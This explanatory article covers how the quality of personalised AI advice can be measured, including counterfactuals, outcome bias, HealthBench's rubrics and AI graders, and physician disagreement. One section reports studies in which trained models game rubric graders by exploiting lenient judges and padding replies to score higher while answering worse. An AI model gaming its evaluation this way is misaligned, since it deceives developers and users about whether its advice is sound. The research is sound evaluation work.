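# Measuring the quality of AI advice given for one person's situation

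## Why one piece of advice is hard to mark right or wrong

People ask AI systems such as ChatGPT what to do about an illness, a job, a business or a quarrel. The reply is advice for one person's situation, and its quality is hard to measure because a question such as whether to resign has no answer key, as an exam question does. The person who asks also sees only the outcome of the choice they make and can't compare it with what would have happened otherwise.

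In an invented but ordinary case, Lena is 34 and has worked for eight years in the accounts department of a large insurance company. A three-year-old software firm with 20 employees has offered her a job. The work sounds more interesting, but the pay is a little lower and the firm may not exist in five years. She describes all this to an AI system and asks whether she should accept the offer. The system recommends that she does.

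### The outcome nobody sees

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the difficulty its standard form, using a model that he credits to his fellow statistician Donald Rubin. Let u be the person, here Lena. Let t (for "treatment") mean that she takes the new job and c (for "control") that she stays. Let Y be some measure of how things turn out, say her average yearly earnings over the next ten years. Lena then has two potential outcomes: Y(u, t), what she would earn if she moved, and Y(u, c), what she would earn if she stayed. The individual effect of moving is the difference:

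Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)

If Lena moves, her payslips show Y(u, t), and Y(u, c) is the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened to the same person under the option not taken. If she stays, Y(u, c) is observed and Y(u, t) is the counterfactual. Nobody ever observes both numbers, so nobody can observe the difference between them. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. Better record-keeping does not solve it, because even a perfect record of Lena's years at the start-up cannot show what would have happened under the other option.

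The advice also has an effect separate from that of the job. For this effect, t means that Lena gets the advice and c means that she does not. If she would have resigned anyway, the individual effect of the advice is zero, even if the new job suits her well.

Holland describes two ways round the problem. One is to assume that conditions stay the same. To learn what a light switch does, a person flicks it on and off and assumes that nothing else in the room changes. This works only if the result of "off" does not depend on when somebody tries it, and if having tried "off" does not affect what happens under "on". An n-of-1 trial, in which one patient tries the options repeatedly in random order, relies on much the same assumption. Lena cannot use this approach, because a year at the start-up changes her skills, her contacts and her CV, and she may not be able to go back. Using Danish employment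 registers for 1992 to 2012, Sorenson, Dahl and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Startup Employees Earn More in the Long Run?* that people who had worked for a small start-up rarely returned to the large employers that pay more.

The other way gives up on the individual and asks about a population. The average effect, T, is the mean of the individual effects, and simple algebra splits it in two:

T = E[Y(u, t) − Y(u, c)] = E[Y(u, t)] − E[Y(u, c)]

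Here E stands for the average over everyone in the population. The split matters because different people can supply the two halves. Those who move give information about E[Y(u, t)], and those who stay give information about E[Y(u, c)]. Suppose an all-knowing observer could fill in both outcomes for Lena and three colleagues, in thousands of euros a year:

| Person | Earnings after moving | Earnings after staying | Individual effect | What the person does |
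|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 44 | 50 | −6 | moves |
| Omar | 46 | 42 | +4 | moves |
| Ruth | 60 | 66 | −6 | stays |
| Jan | 58 | 62 | −4 | stays |
| Average | 52 | 55 | −3 | |

In practice, an observer sees only one earnings figure per person. If a lottery decided who moved in a large group, the observer could still estimate the average effect well, because movers and stayers would be alike on average. But the estimate would not show that Omar gains from moving while the others lose money.

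### Who moves, and when the result arrives

People aren't assigned to jobs at random, though, and in the table those who move differ from those who stay. The two movers earn 45 on average and the two stayers 64, a gap of 19, which is more than six times the true average effect. Moving accounts for only 1 of those 19, since the movers, Lena and Omar, would have averaged 46 had they stayed. The other 18 is the amount by which Ruth and Jan would out-earn them if all four stayed, perhaps because Ruth and Jan have more experience. This is called confounding, where a third factor affects both what people do and how things turn out, so a simple comparison misleads.

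The Danish data have the same problem on a larger scale. Sorenson and colleagues found that people who joined start-ups, which they define as firms up to four years old, earned about 17% less over the following ten years than people who joined large, established firms. Nearly half of that gap arose because start-ups tend to hire people who would earn less at any employer. An adviser who told Lena that moving would cut her earnings by 17% would therefore overstate the loss. Adjusting for education and experience helps, but no register records every difference between people who accept such an offer and people who decline it.

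An economist at the University of Chicago did find a way to draw lots. Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, set up a website where people who could not make up their minds let a virtual coin decide. In about a year he collected 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 of them on the question "Should I quit my job". The coin is an adviser that knows nothing about the client, and people took some notice of it all the same. On important questions, those whom the coin told to make a change were about 11 percentage points more likely to report having made one two months later. The people who changed were younger, poorer, less educated and less often married than those who did not, so comparing their happiness directly would repeat the mistake in the table. Levitt compared people by what the coin told them, and then scaled up the result:

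effect of changing = (average happiness after "change" − average happiness after "don't change") ÷ (share who changed after "change" − share who changed after "don't change")

If the two groups differed by a hypothetical 0.1 points on a seven-point happiness scale, and the coin had changed the decisions of 11% of participants, the estimated effect of changing would be 0.1 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.9 points. This calculation is valid only if the coin affects happiness solely through the decision. On important questions, Levitt found that people whose coin flip came up for change were happier after six months. His estimate applies to people so undecided that a coin could sway them, it relies on self-reported happiness, and many participants never answered the follow-up surveys. It is also an average, like T, so changing could still make Lena less happy.

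The outcome may also take years to measure. If the advice Lena received is judged by ten years of earnings, the result comes in ten years. By then, any number of recessions, illnesses and changes of boss will have affected those earnings, and the AI model that advised her will be long out of use. Measuring earnings early is a poor substitute because it misses the effects of later events. Part of the start-up penalty in Denmark arose after young firms failed, when spells of unemployment slowed their former employees' earnings growth for years. Asking people soon after the decision whether they chose well does not help much either. In Levitt's surveys, their answers at two months had a correlation of only 0.10 with happiness at six months, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

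### Good decisions that end badly

Suppose Lena moves and the firm goes bankrupt after 18 months. If the firm had two years of funding and a growing list of customers when she got the advice, recommending the job may still have been sound and the bankruptcy bad luck. Decision quality is how good a choice was given what could be known when the person made it, whatever happened later.

People often judge a decision by its outcome, even when they think they shouldn't. In the first of five experiments in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to go ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it killed 8% of patients. Students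 gave the decision an average of 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when they read elsewhere in the questionnaire that the man had died. Across all matched cases, the success version scored 0.70 points higher. When eight of the students were asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven showed the same bias.

People might treat a patient's death as a clue that the physician overlooked something. Later experiments controlled for this possibility. In one, the instructions stated that the physician had no further information and did not perform the operation, and the analysis kept only ratings from people who agreed that the outcome was irrelevant to their ratings. Good outcomes still raised the ratings by 2.9 points on a scale from −30 to 30. In another, 111 students considered letting a fellow student choose between decks of cards for them,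 and both would win money if the card was red. The students became more willing to hand over the choice after the fellow student won twice and less willing after two losses, even in a version where the loser had reasoned better than the winner.

Seeing the counterfactual outcome would not have helped these judges. In an experiment with money gambles, Baron and Hershey told people what the rejected option would have paid. Someone who took a sure $200 over an 80% chance of $300 was rated 15.1 (on the same scale from −30 to 30) if the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if it would have paid $300. The choice and the odds were identical. So even if people could learn what Lena would have earned at the insurance company, they would probably misjudge her adviser because of it.

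The original samples were small, and in the first experiment students gave equal ratings to nearly half of the matched pairs. A much larger replication, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023), found a bigger effect. Each of its 692 online participants read one version of the bypass case, and the average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Most of them thought that outcomes should count, so some may have meant something else by a good decision. But among the 44 who said that outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.75 points. This is a reason to keep the bankruptcy out of the file when asking a panel to grade Lena's advice.

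Outcomes still provide some evidence. Baron and Hershey allow that they can fairly inform a judgment when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, and that people can learn from them over a run of similar decisions. But a single outcome provides little evidence. Suppose a good adviser's recommendations succeed 70% of the time and an idle adviser's 50%, and Lena's adviser is equally likely to be either. Out of 200 such advisers, 100 are good and 100 idle. If each makes one recommendation, the good advisers produce 70 successes and the idle ones 50, so after a success the probability that the adviser is good is 70 out of 120, or 58%. The good advisers produce 30 failures and the idle ones 50, so after a failure the probability is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%. Either result moves the probability a little from 50%, but neither is enough to establish which kind of adviser Lena has.

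A record of many recommendations is stronger evidence than a single outcome. After 14 successes in 20 recommendations, the probability that the adviser is good rises to 84%, and after 35 in 50 it rises to 98%. The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and equally hard, and that everyone can recognize a success. Confounding is still a problem, because an adviser with easy clients will look good under this calculation.

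### The groups a person belongs to

A track record requires other cases, and somebody has to decide which ones resemble Lena's. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different success rates, and the data do not determine which group's rate applies to that person. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) adapts a definition by the philosopher Alan Hájek, under which the problem arises when someone belongs to two groups that have different rates and neither group contains the other.

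In one example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 10 paid and the rest sneaked in. The spectators include ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he is judged as a spectator, 10% as a Boy Scout and 33% as a Canadian. Using the figure for Boy Scouts instead of the one for all spectators is easy to defend, because the smaller group lies inside the larger one and fits Alfred more closely. There is no such rule for choosing between Boy Scouts and Canadians, and no data on Canadian Boy Scouts as a group because Alfred is the only one.

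Lena's case has both features. Sorenson and colleagues found that people who joined a start-up before it had 50 employees earned 10% to 15% less over the next decade than comparable people elsewhere, while those who joined a start-up that had already passed 50 earned 2% to 4% more. Her start-up has 20 employees, so the small-firm figure is the better guide. But she is also an accountant, a woman of 34 and someone with eight years at one employer, and the figure may be different for each of these groups. Narrowing the class until it fits her exactly leaves nobody else in it, and in that sense her case is unique.

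Lena's case may still help to test an adviser as one of many. Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when a model makes predictions about many people. Suppose two models predict whether new hires will still be with the firm after three years, and for the same thousand people one model gives a probability of 70% and the other 50%. Those thousand people form their own reference class. If 520 of them are still there after three years, the 70% model was wrong about the group, and its makers can correct it. Two models therefore cannot keep disagreeing widely about a large share of the population while both fit the data equally well. They can keep disagreeing about Lena alone, because both 70% and 50% are compatible with her staying three years and with her leaving sooner.

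Pooling of this kind works for predictions whose results someone eventually sees, but it does not reveal the missing potential outcome. A model might predict perfectly who stays at a start-up yet fail to predict who would have been better off elsewhere.

### Facts, predictions and values

The recommendation to Lena has several parts, which need different tests. Some are factual claims about how long her notice period is, what happens to her company pension if she resigns, and when the shares become hers. Anyone with the contract and the relevant law can check these claims on the day she gets the answer. Errors in them can be serious, but they are the easiest to catch.

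Other parts of the advice are predictions, for instance that the firm has a 60% chance of surviving three years. Whether that one firm survives is little evidence of whether the estimate was right. Over many predictions, a judge can check calibration, the match between the adviser's stated confidence and how often the adviser turns out to be right. About 60% of the firms given a 60% chance should survive, for example. A judge can't check the calibration of an adviser who only says that the firm "could do well", because that gives no probability to compare with the outcomes.

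The remaining question is whether the choice suits Lena. Two people with the same offer, facts and forecasts can reasonably decide differently, because one dreads an uncertain income and the other dreads another decade in the accounts department. Measuring outcomes can't settle this until someone decides what counts as a good outcome for her.

Medicine has the most practice with this part. According to the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a patient decision aid at a minimum makes the decision explicit, gives evidence-based information on the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people work out how much each feature matters to them. Researchers can test such an aid by scoring the patient's choice, without waiting for the patient's health to change. They give the patient a short quiz on the options and their risks,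 and ask how much the patient cares about particular features, such as avoiding surgery or living longer. Then they compare these ratings with what the patient chose. The choice counts as informed and values-concordant if the quiz score reaches a set mark and the patient chose the option that the ratings favour.

The method applies easily to Lena's case. She would have to know roughly how people fare after joining small start-ups and what she would give up at the insurance company. If she then rated interesting work far above a steady income and took the job, her choice would pass, and the bankruptcy 18 months later would not change the score. The ratings are the weak point because people often form their preferences while talking a decision through. An AI system that praises adventure for half an hour may produce the values that its recommendation then matches. Asking for the ratings before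 the conversation reduces this risk but misses any genuine change of mind. The evidence here is also rather thin. According to Cochrane's summary of the review, further research could strengthen confidence in the findings on whether people choose in line with what matters most to them.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A judge's verdict on any part of the advice has to be both reliable and valid. Reliability is the degree to which different judges, or one judge on two occasions, give the same verdict. Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks what it is meant to measure. If three career counsellors read Lena's exchange and give it 2, 5 and 9 out of 10, the scores are unreliable, and their average deserves little trust. If all three give it 2 because they have heard about the bankruptcy, the scores are reliable but have low validity, because they reflect luck more than the quality of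 the advice.

The same goes for AI judges, which developers now commonly use because they are fast and cheap. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that an open-ended question has too many acceptable answers to list, so someone or something has to judge the response. She cites a 2023 experiment in which adding sample evaluations to GPT-4's instructions raised its consistency as a judge from 65% to 77.5%. The experimenters cautioned that a consistent judge may make the same mistake every time.

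Reliability is easier to measure than validity because it requires only a second opinion. Validity requires a standard to compare the verdict with, and for personal advice the obvious standards give different results. Two months after the coin toss, Levitt's participants reported how happy they were and whether they thought they had made the correct decision, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.18. A study that scored advice by happiness could easily rank two advisers in the opposite order from a study that scored it by satisfaction with the decision.

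Evaluators use four approaches. With a rubric, a human or AI grader marks the reply against a list of criteria, each worth points. With expert judgment, people who know the field read the case and say whether the advice was sound. An outcome comparison compares people who received the advice with people who did not, preferably with a lottery deciding who gets it. An n-of-1 trial studies one person and suits stable conditions and treatments that wear off quickly.

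## HealthBench: grading health answers against a checklist

HealthBench is a collection of 5,000 health conversations, each with a rubric, or checklist, for grading the reply an AI model writes next. Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released it in May 2025. The grader sees only the conversation and the reply, not what happens to the patient afterwards, so the score reflects decision quality and isn't affected by luck.

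### Conversations and criteria

OpenAI had AI models generate some of the conversations, and others came from people who probed models for weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations run over several turns, cover many languages and medical specialties, and include both patients and health workers as users. OpenAI selected them for difficulty, so a model that scores 60% may score higher on everyday questions.

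The 262 physicians who worked on the benchmark had practised in 60 countries. They wrote 48,562 different criteria, or about ten for each conversation. Most apply to a single conversation. For instance, a reply to a woman with diabetes who dreads insulin injections should address her fear of needles. But 34 general criteria, called the consensus criteria, recur across 3,671 of the conversations. They cover behaviour that several physicians agreed was important, such as recognising an emergency.

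Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, breaks the criteria down by subject. About 39% concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context, 8% clear communication, and 4% following the user's instructions. Awareness of context includes asking for missing information.

### From criteria to a score

Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. Positive points reward something the reply should contain, and negative points penalise an error. The score for one reply is:

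score = points of all the criteria that the reply meets ÷ total of the positive points on the list

In an invented case, a father writes that his six-week-old daughter has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. Fever at that age can mean a serious infection, so she needs a doctor at once. The checklist has four criteria, and two models reply:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
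| Tells the father to take the baby to hospital now | +10 | met | not met |
| Lists warning signs such as a rash or trouble breathing | +5 | met | met |
| Asks how he took the temperature | +5 | not met | met |
| Gives a dose of medicine without knowing the baby's weight | −8 | met | not met |
| Score | | 7/20 = 35% | 10/20 = 50% |

Reply A earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points. The maximum is 20 because avoiding an error earns no points. A reply that met only the last criterion would score −8/20, or −40%. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, or zero if that average is negative.

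Reply B wins even though it leaves out the most important advice.

### An AI model as grader

One run of the full test requires roughly 50,000 verdicts, far too many for physicians, so OpenAI gave the job to its model GPT-4.1. The model grades one criterion at a time. It receives the conversation, the reply and the criterion, decides whether the reply meets it, and adds a short explanation.

To check the grader, OpenAI compared its verdicts with 60,896 that physicians had given on the consensus criteria. Simple percentage agreement would flatter a lazy grader here. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right in 77% of cases. OpenAI therefore used a measure called macro F1. For each of the two verdicts, it combines precision (how often the grader is right when it gives that verdict) with recall (how many of the physicians' verdicts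 of that kind it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The lazy grader scores 0.87 and 0, so its macro F1 is 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Physicians compared with one another in the same way scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the type of conversation, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

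That is evidence of reliability, but AI graders may still share blind spots that physicians don't have. There are signs of this in mental health. Experiments in *CounselBench* (2025), a benchmark of counselling questions, found that AI judges systematically overrated models' replies and overlooked safety concerns that human experts had identified. OpenAI also has an interest in the results, since it built the test, supplied the grader and sells some of the models tested. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a clinician-reviewed subset of the mental health conversations, addresses this conflict of interest by using judges from several companies.

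Scores from different graders are hard to compare. When Inspect Evals reran the test with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as grader, OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5% instead of the published 60%. On a subset of difficult conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% instead of 2%. The reruns used only 250 conversations, but with standard errors of about two percentage points, chance does not explain gaps this large. The change of grader is a likely reason, though the software and some model versions also differed.

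### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In OpenAI's original results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 16%, GPT-4o 32% and o3, the best model at the time, 60%. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 conversations, GPT-4o scored 0% and o3 32%. When the grader applied only the 34 consensus criteria, OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-4o and 92.8% for o3. Both models did well on the consensus criteria, so most of o3's improvement over GPT-4o was on the longer lists written for particular conversations.

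Physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13%. Those who could see and edit replies from OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, and the models alone scored 49%. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reported OpenAI's conclusion that models already outperformed experts at this task. The 13% score does not mean that the physicians' advice was mostly wrong, because the checklist also gives points for details that a busy doctor would leave out. A doctor who answers the father with "Take her to hospital now" has given the advice that matters but misses the points for warning signs and follow-up questions.

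A successor, HealthBench Professional, followed in April 2026. It tests work that clinicians do: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. About a third of the examples come from physicians who deliberately looked for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. This time the physicians who wrote comparison replies had unlimited time and access to the internet. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

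| Respondent | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

As of July 2026, the highest score on LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, a third-party leaderboard, was 60.5, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That score is adjusted for length, which lowers the scores of long replies relative to short ones. OpenAI still tests its newest models on HealthBench. Nineteen days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the model's HealthBench results because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

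### When physicians disagree about the same reply

Disagreement among physicians limits how closely a grader can agree with them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the sources of disagreement in the 60,896 verdicts. These came from 186 physicians and covered 29,511 cases, each being one criterion applied to one reply. Nearly every case was judged by exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of all cases.

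Chance could account for much of the remaining 77.5% agreement. Two people who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would agree in about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²).

Borgohain and Mariathas counted "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted a model in which each verdict is the sum of four parts:

verdict = overall average + physician effect + criterion effect + residual

The physician effect captures how lenient a physician is in general, and the criterion effect how easy a criterion is to meet. The residual is everything left over. The variance, which measures how much the verdicts differ, divides up as follows:

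| Component | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Physicians' general strictness or leniency therefore explains very little of their disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. The physicians may still differ in accuracy, which methods that weight experts by their record try to measure.

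They treat the residual as noise in the physicians' judgment: partly a physician's reaction to a particular case, and partly chance variation from one day to the next. But the model has no term for the quality of the individual reply, so real differences between replies also end up in the residual. Suppose two physicians grade 100 replies on one criterion and agree on every reply, passing 75 and failing 25. The physician effect is zero because both pass the same number, and the criterion effect is zero because there is only one criterion. All the variance is therefore residual, even though the physicians never disagree.

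We can use the 22.5% figure to estimate how much of the residual is disagreement. Two verdicts on the same case have a variance of 0.5 if they differ and 0 if they match, so the average variance within a case is about 0.225 × 0.5 = 0.113. Subtracting the physician effect leaves 0.108, or roughly 73% of the residual. The other 27% reflects differences between cases on which the physicians agreed. About 60% of the total variance is therefore disagreement over the same reply, and 22% is real difference between replies. Borgohain and Mariathas are right that disagreement is large and that strict or lenient individuals don't explain it, but their figure of 81.8% overstates the amount of disagreement.

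Their next result avoids this problem because it concerns the splits themselves. Other physicians had labelled many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty involved. Graders split in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases with medical uncertainty, where nobody knows the answer, and 28.0% of cases where information was missing or the question was ambiguous. The odds of a split were 2.55 times as high in the last group as with no uncertainty, whereas medical uncertainty made practically no difference (an odds ratio of 1.01).

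A plausible explanation is that physicians can agree that a good reply should admit when the evidence on a treatment is divided, but they may imagine different patients when details are missing. If the father hasn't mentioned his daughter's age, one physician may picture a newborn and another a toddler, and they'll grade the same reply differently. The same problem arises whenever graders don't know the person's circumstances. Still, the labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, and the comparison is observational. Physicians disagreed in 30.0% of cases on criteria about asking for context and in 19.2% on criteria about hedging, so part of the difference may come from what the criteria require.

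Some disagreement might disappear if the same physician graded the case again, but no physician in the data graded a case twice, so we can't tell how much. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who reviewed a slide with atypical cells twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### What a list written in advance leaves out

HealthBench's physicians wrote most criteria before the models under test existed. They could list what a good reply should contain but could not foresee every way a reply might go wrong, and the points reflect this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified the criteria and found that 76.1% of HealthBench's points reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 22.5% depend on the absence of something undesirable or on the judge checking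 that a claim is true.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that checklists can miss serious flaws in an answer. Researchers edited an AI model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them before and after with checklists similar to HealthBench's. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about one point. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised the score by 0.3 points, since no criterion forbade the test. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points. Naming one more item from the checklist, without discussing it, raised the score by 7.3 points.

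Penalty criteria are the obvious remedy, and HealthBench has some. The study proposes adding a "failure clause" to each part of the checklist. For example, a part earns nothing if the reply delays urgent care. With these clauses, the unnecessary test lowered the score by 5.8 points. But somebody still has to think of the failure beforehand. A physician who reads the reply without a checklist can object to a mistake nobody predicted, although two such physicians may object to different things.

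The 34 consensus criteria are also too general to capture what is particular about a case. A rubric for Lena, the accountant with an offer from a start-up, might include "mentions the risk that the firm could fail". Almost any reply would pass, including one that ignored her savings and her wish for more interesting work. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (OpenAI, 2026) makes the related criticism that most mental health evaluations had concentrated on emergencies and used broad, predefined criteria. OpenAI developed the new benchmark with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover everyday conversations as well.

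In *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* (2025), Mallinar and colleagues at Google tried to fit the checklist to each user automatically. They replaced broad ratings, such as a 1-to-5 score for how well a reply uses the person's health data, with many narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply mentions the user's high blood sugar. A fixed list of these questions would be very long and mostly irrelevant to any one person, so an AI model picks the ones that matter for the user's question and data. In tests on diabetes, heart disease and obesity, both experts and non-experts agreed more among themselves when they used these adaptive rubrics than when they used the rating scales, and they took about half the time.

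Narrow questions help graders agree because they leave less to judgment. Graders can easily tell whether a reply mentions blood sugar, but it is harder to judge whether the reply gives blood sugar the right weight, and a yes or no question may not cover that. HealthBench's criteria have yes or no answers, yet its physicians still disagree in more than a fifth of cases. Wording the criteria better would probably not reduce this disagreement much, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that the criterion being applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement.

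### Points as value judgments

In the case of the feverish baby, Reply B beat Reply A by 50% to 35%. If the physician had set the penalty for the careless dose at −4 instead of −8, Reply A would have scored 11/20, or 55%, and won. The ranking of the same two replies therefore depends on the physician's opinion of how bad it is to give a dose without knowing the baby's weight, compared with how good it is to send her to hospital.

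The choice of weights also changes the ranking of real models. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, scored ten models on 809 measures of helpful and harmful behaviour. The models differed by 15.9 percentage points in how often they did desirable things and by 38.6 points in how often they avoided undesirable ones. Giving more weight to avoiding harm therefore favours different models from giving more weight to being helpful.

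The length adjustment is another such choice, because someone had to decide how many points a shorter reply is worth. According to LLM Reference, GPT-5.6 Sol's replies on HealthBench Hard averaged 1,751 characters, and the adjustment raised its score from 31.1 to 33.1.

Every grading method requires judgments about how much each part of an answer matters, and a rubric at least makes them public. A physician who rates a reply 7 out of 10 has also weighed the advice about the dose against the advice about going to hospital, but nobody else can see how. Critics can change the weights in a published rubric and recompute the scores. A ranking that stays the same under many reasonable sets of weights deserves more trust than one that depends on a single set.

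### When the checklist becomes the training target

Developers also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to the same question, each reply receives a score called a reward, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can supply the reward. Health advice has no such check, so an AI grader scores each reply against a rubric.

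A good argument for grading against a checklist is that it can reduce reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Reward hacking happens easily when a single number represents everything good about a reply, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that explicit criteria leave fewer ways to do it. But experiments in 2026 found that models trained on rubrics still exploited both the grader and the checklist.

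Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical questions. In one run the grader was GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and often lenient, and in another it was the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the model had newly learned to satisfy, and asked three leading AI models to grade them again:

exploitation rate = points for new successes that all three judges reject ÷ points for all new successes

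With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% during training, so most of the later progress was spurious. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion, credited it with a point it never stated, or gave it credit for raising the right topic without making the right claim.

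The model trained with the strong grader still learned to write long replies that mentioned everything on the checklist. Three judges preferred its replies to those of the original, untrained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's replies on 78.4% when they didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's replies scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

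Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the checklists are to blame, because they focus much more on what to include than on what to avoid. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on adding up the points. A hard criterion and an easy one with the same number of points earn the same reward, so a model that can't reliably recognise an emergency can make up the lost points on easy criteria, such as reminding everyone to drink enough water.

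To test this, the researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical checklists. Its HealthBench score on the criteria for particular conversations, the kind of figure developers usually publish, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that conversation. One of them required that advice to seek care not be buried in a long text.

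Length alone did not cause the fall. When the researchers trained the model to write 42% shorter replies, its score on the consensus criteria was still only 27.1. Giving the criteria different weights did not help either (25.3). The researchers got better results when they sorted the criteria into a few groups, such as what to rule out and where to send the patient, and gave points for a group only if the reply satisfied everything in it.

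In the baby's case, suppose Reply C only tells the father to go to hospital. Under the usual formula it scores 10/20, the same as Reply B, which never mentions hospital. If the advice about hospital and the rule against a careless dose are instead put into one group worth 18 points, and the other two criteria into another worth 10, Reply C satisfies the first group and scores 18/28, or 64%. Reply B satisfies only the second and scores 36%.

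The trained model scored 34.9 on the consensus criteria with the original wording and this kind of grouping, and 36.8 with rewritten groups and failure clauses. With a single overall verdict on the whole checklist, it scored 36.7. So adding up the points accounts for roughly a third of the drop in score caused by training. Every version remained far below the untrained model's 54.1, partly because points for different groups were still added together and longer replies still earned more. The rest of the drop fits Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, and the two explanations could both be right.

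Researchers have proposed other remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that omits a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the list varies from step to step. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty criteria before training begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in an AI grader and observe when a model starts to exploit them, which makes it possible to test detection methods.

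These experiments show that a rising score is weak evidence of better advice if a model has trained on similar checklists, unless it also does well on a measure not used in training. They don't show that the leading systems got their HealthBench scores by padding their replies, because they used small models and AI judges, and the harm was not universal. Models trained on checklists for creative and other writing improved even on criteria kept out of training.

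OpenAI published one such comparison in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), which also reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies and that their feedback becomes rubrics. For the comparison, OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to representative health conversations, without AI but with unlimited time. A different panel of physicians then compared these with replies from OpenAI's models. Across 3,500 reviewed responses, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant above the physicians for accuracy, communication, completeness and helpfulness for health decisions. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for context it needed. OpenAI ran the study itself, and the panel, like HealthBench's graders, judged written replies rather than what happened to patients.

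## Expert panels weighted by their record: the Montserrat volcano and AI safety proposals

In July 1995, the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat became active after 400 years of quiet. The authorities had to decide which of the island's roughly 12,000 people should leave their homes. Nobody could have written a checklist for advising the authorities beforehand, because even the scientists monitoring the volcano disagreed about what it would do next. The organisers of the expert panel therefore tested each scientist on questions with known answers and gave more weight to the forecasts of those who did well.

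### Forecasts from 70 scientists

The idea came from a failure on Guadeloupe in 1976. The authorities evacuated people for several months because of an eruption that never developed, while scientists contradicted one another in public. *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how that experience led Aspinall and a colleague to propose a formal procedure. Montserrat was the first volcanic emergency in which scientists used it.

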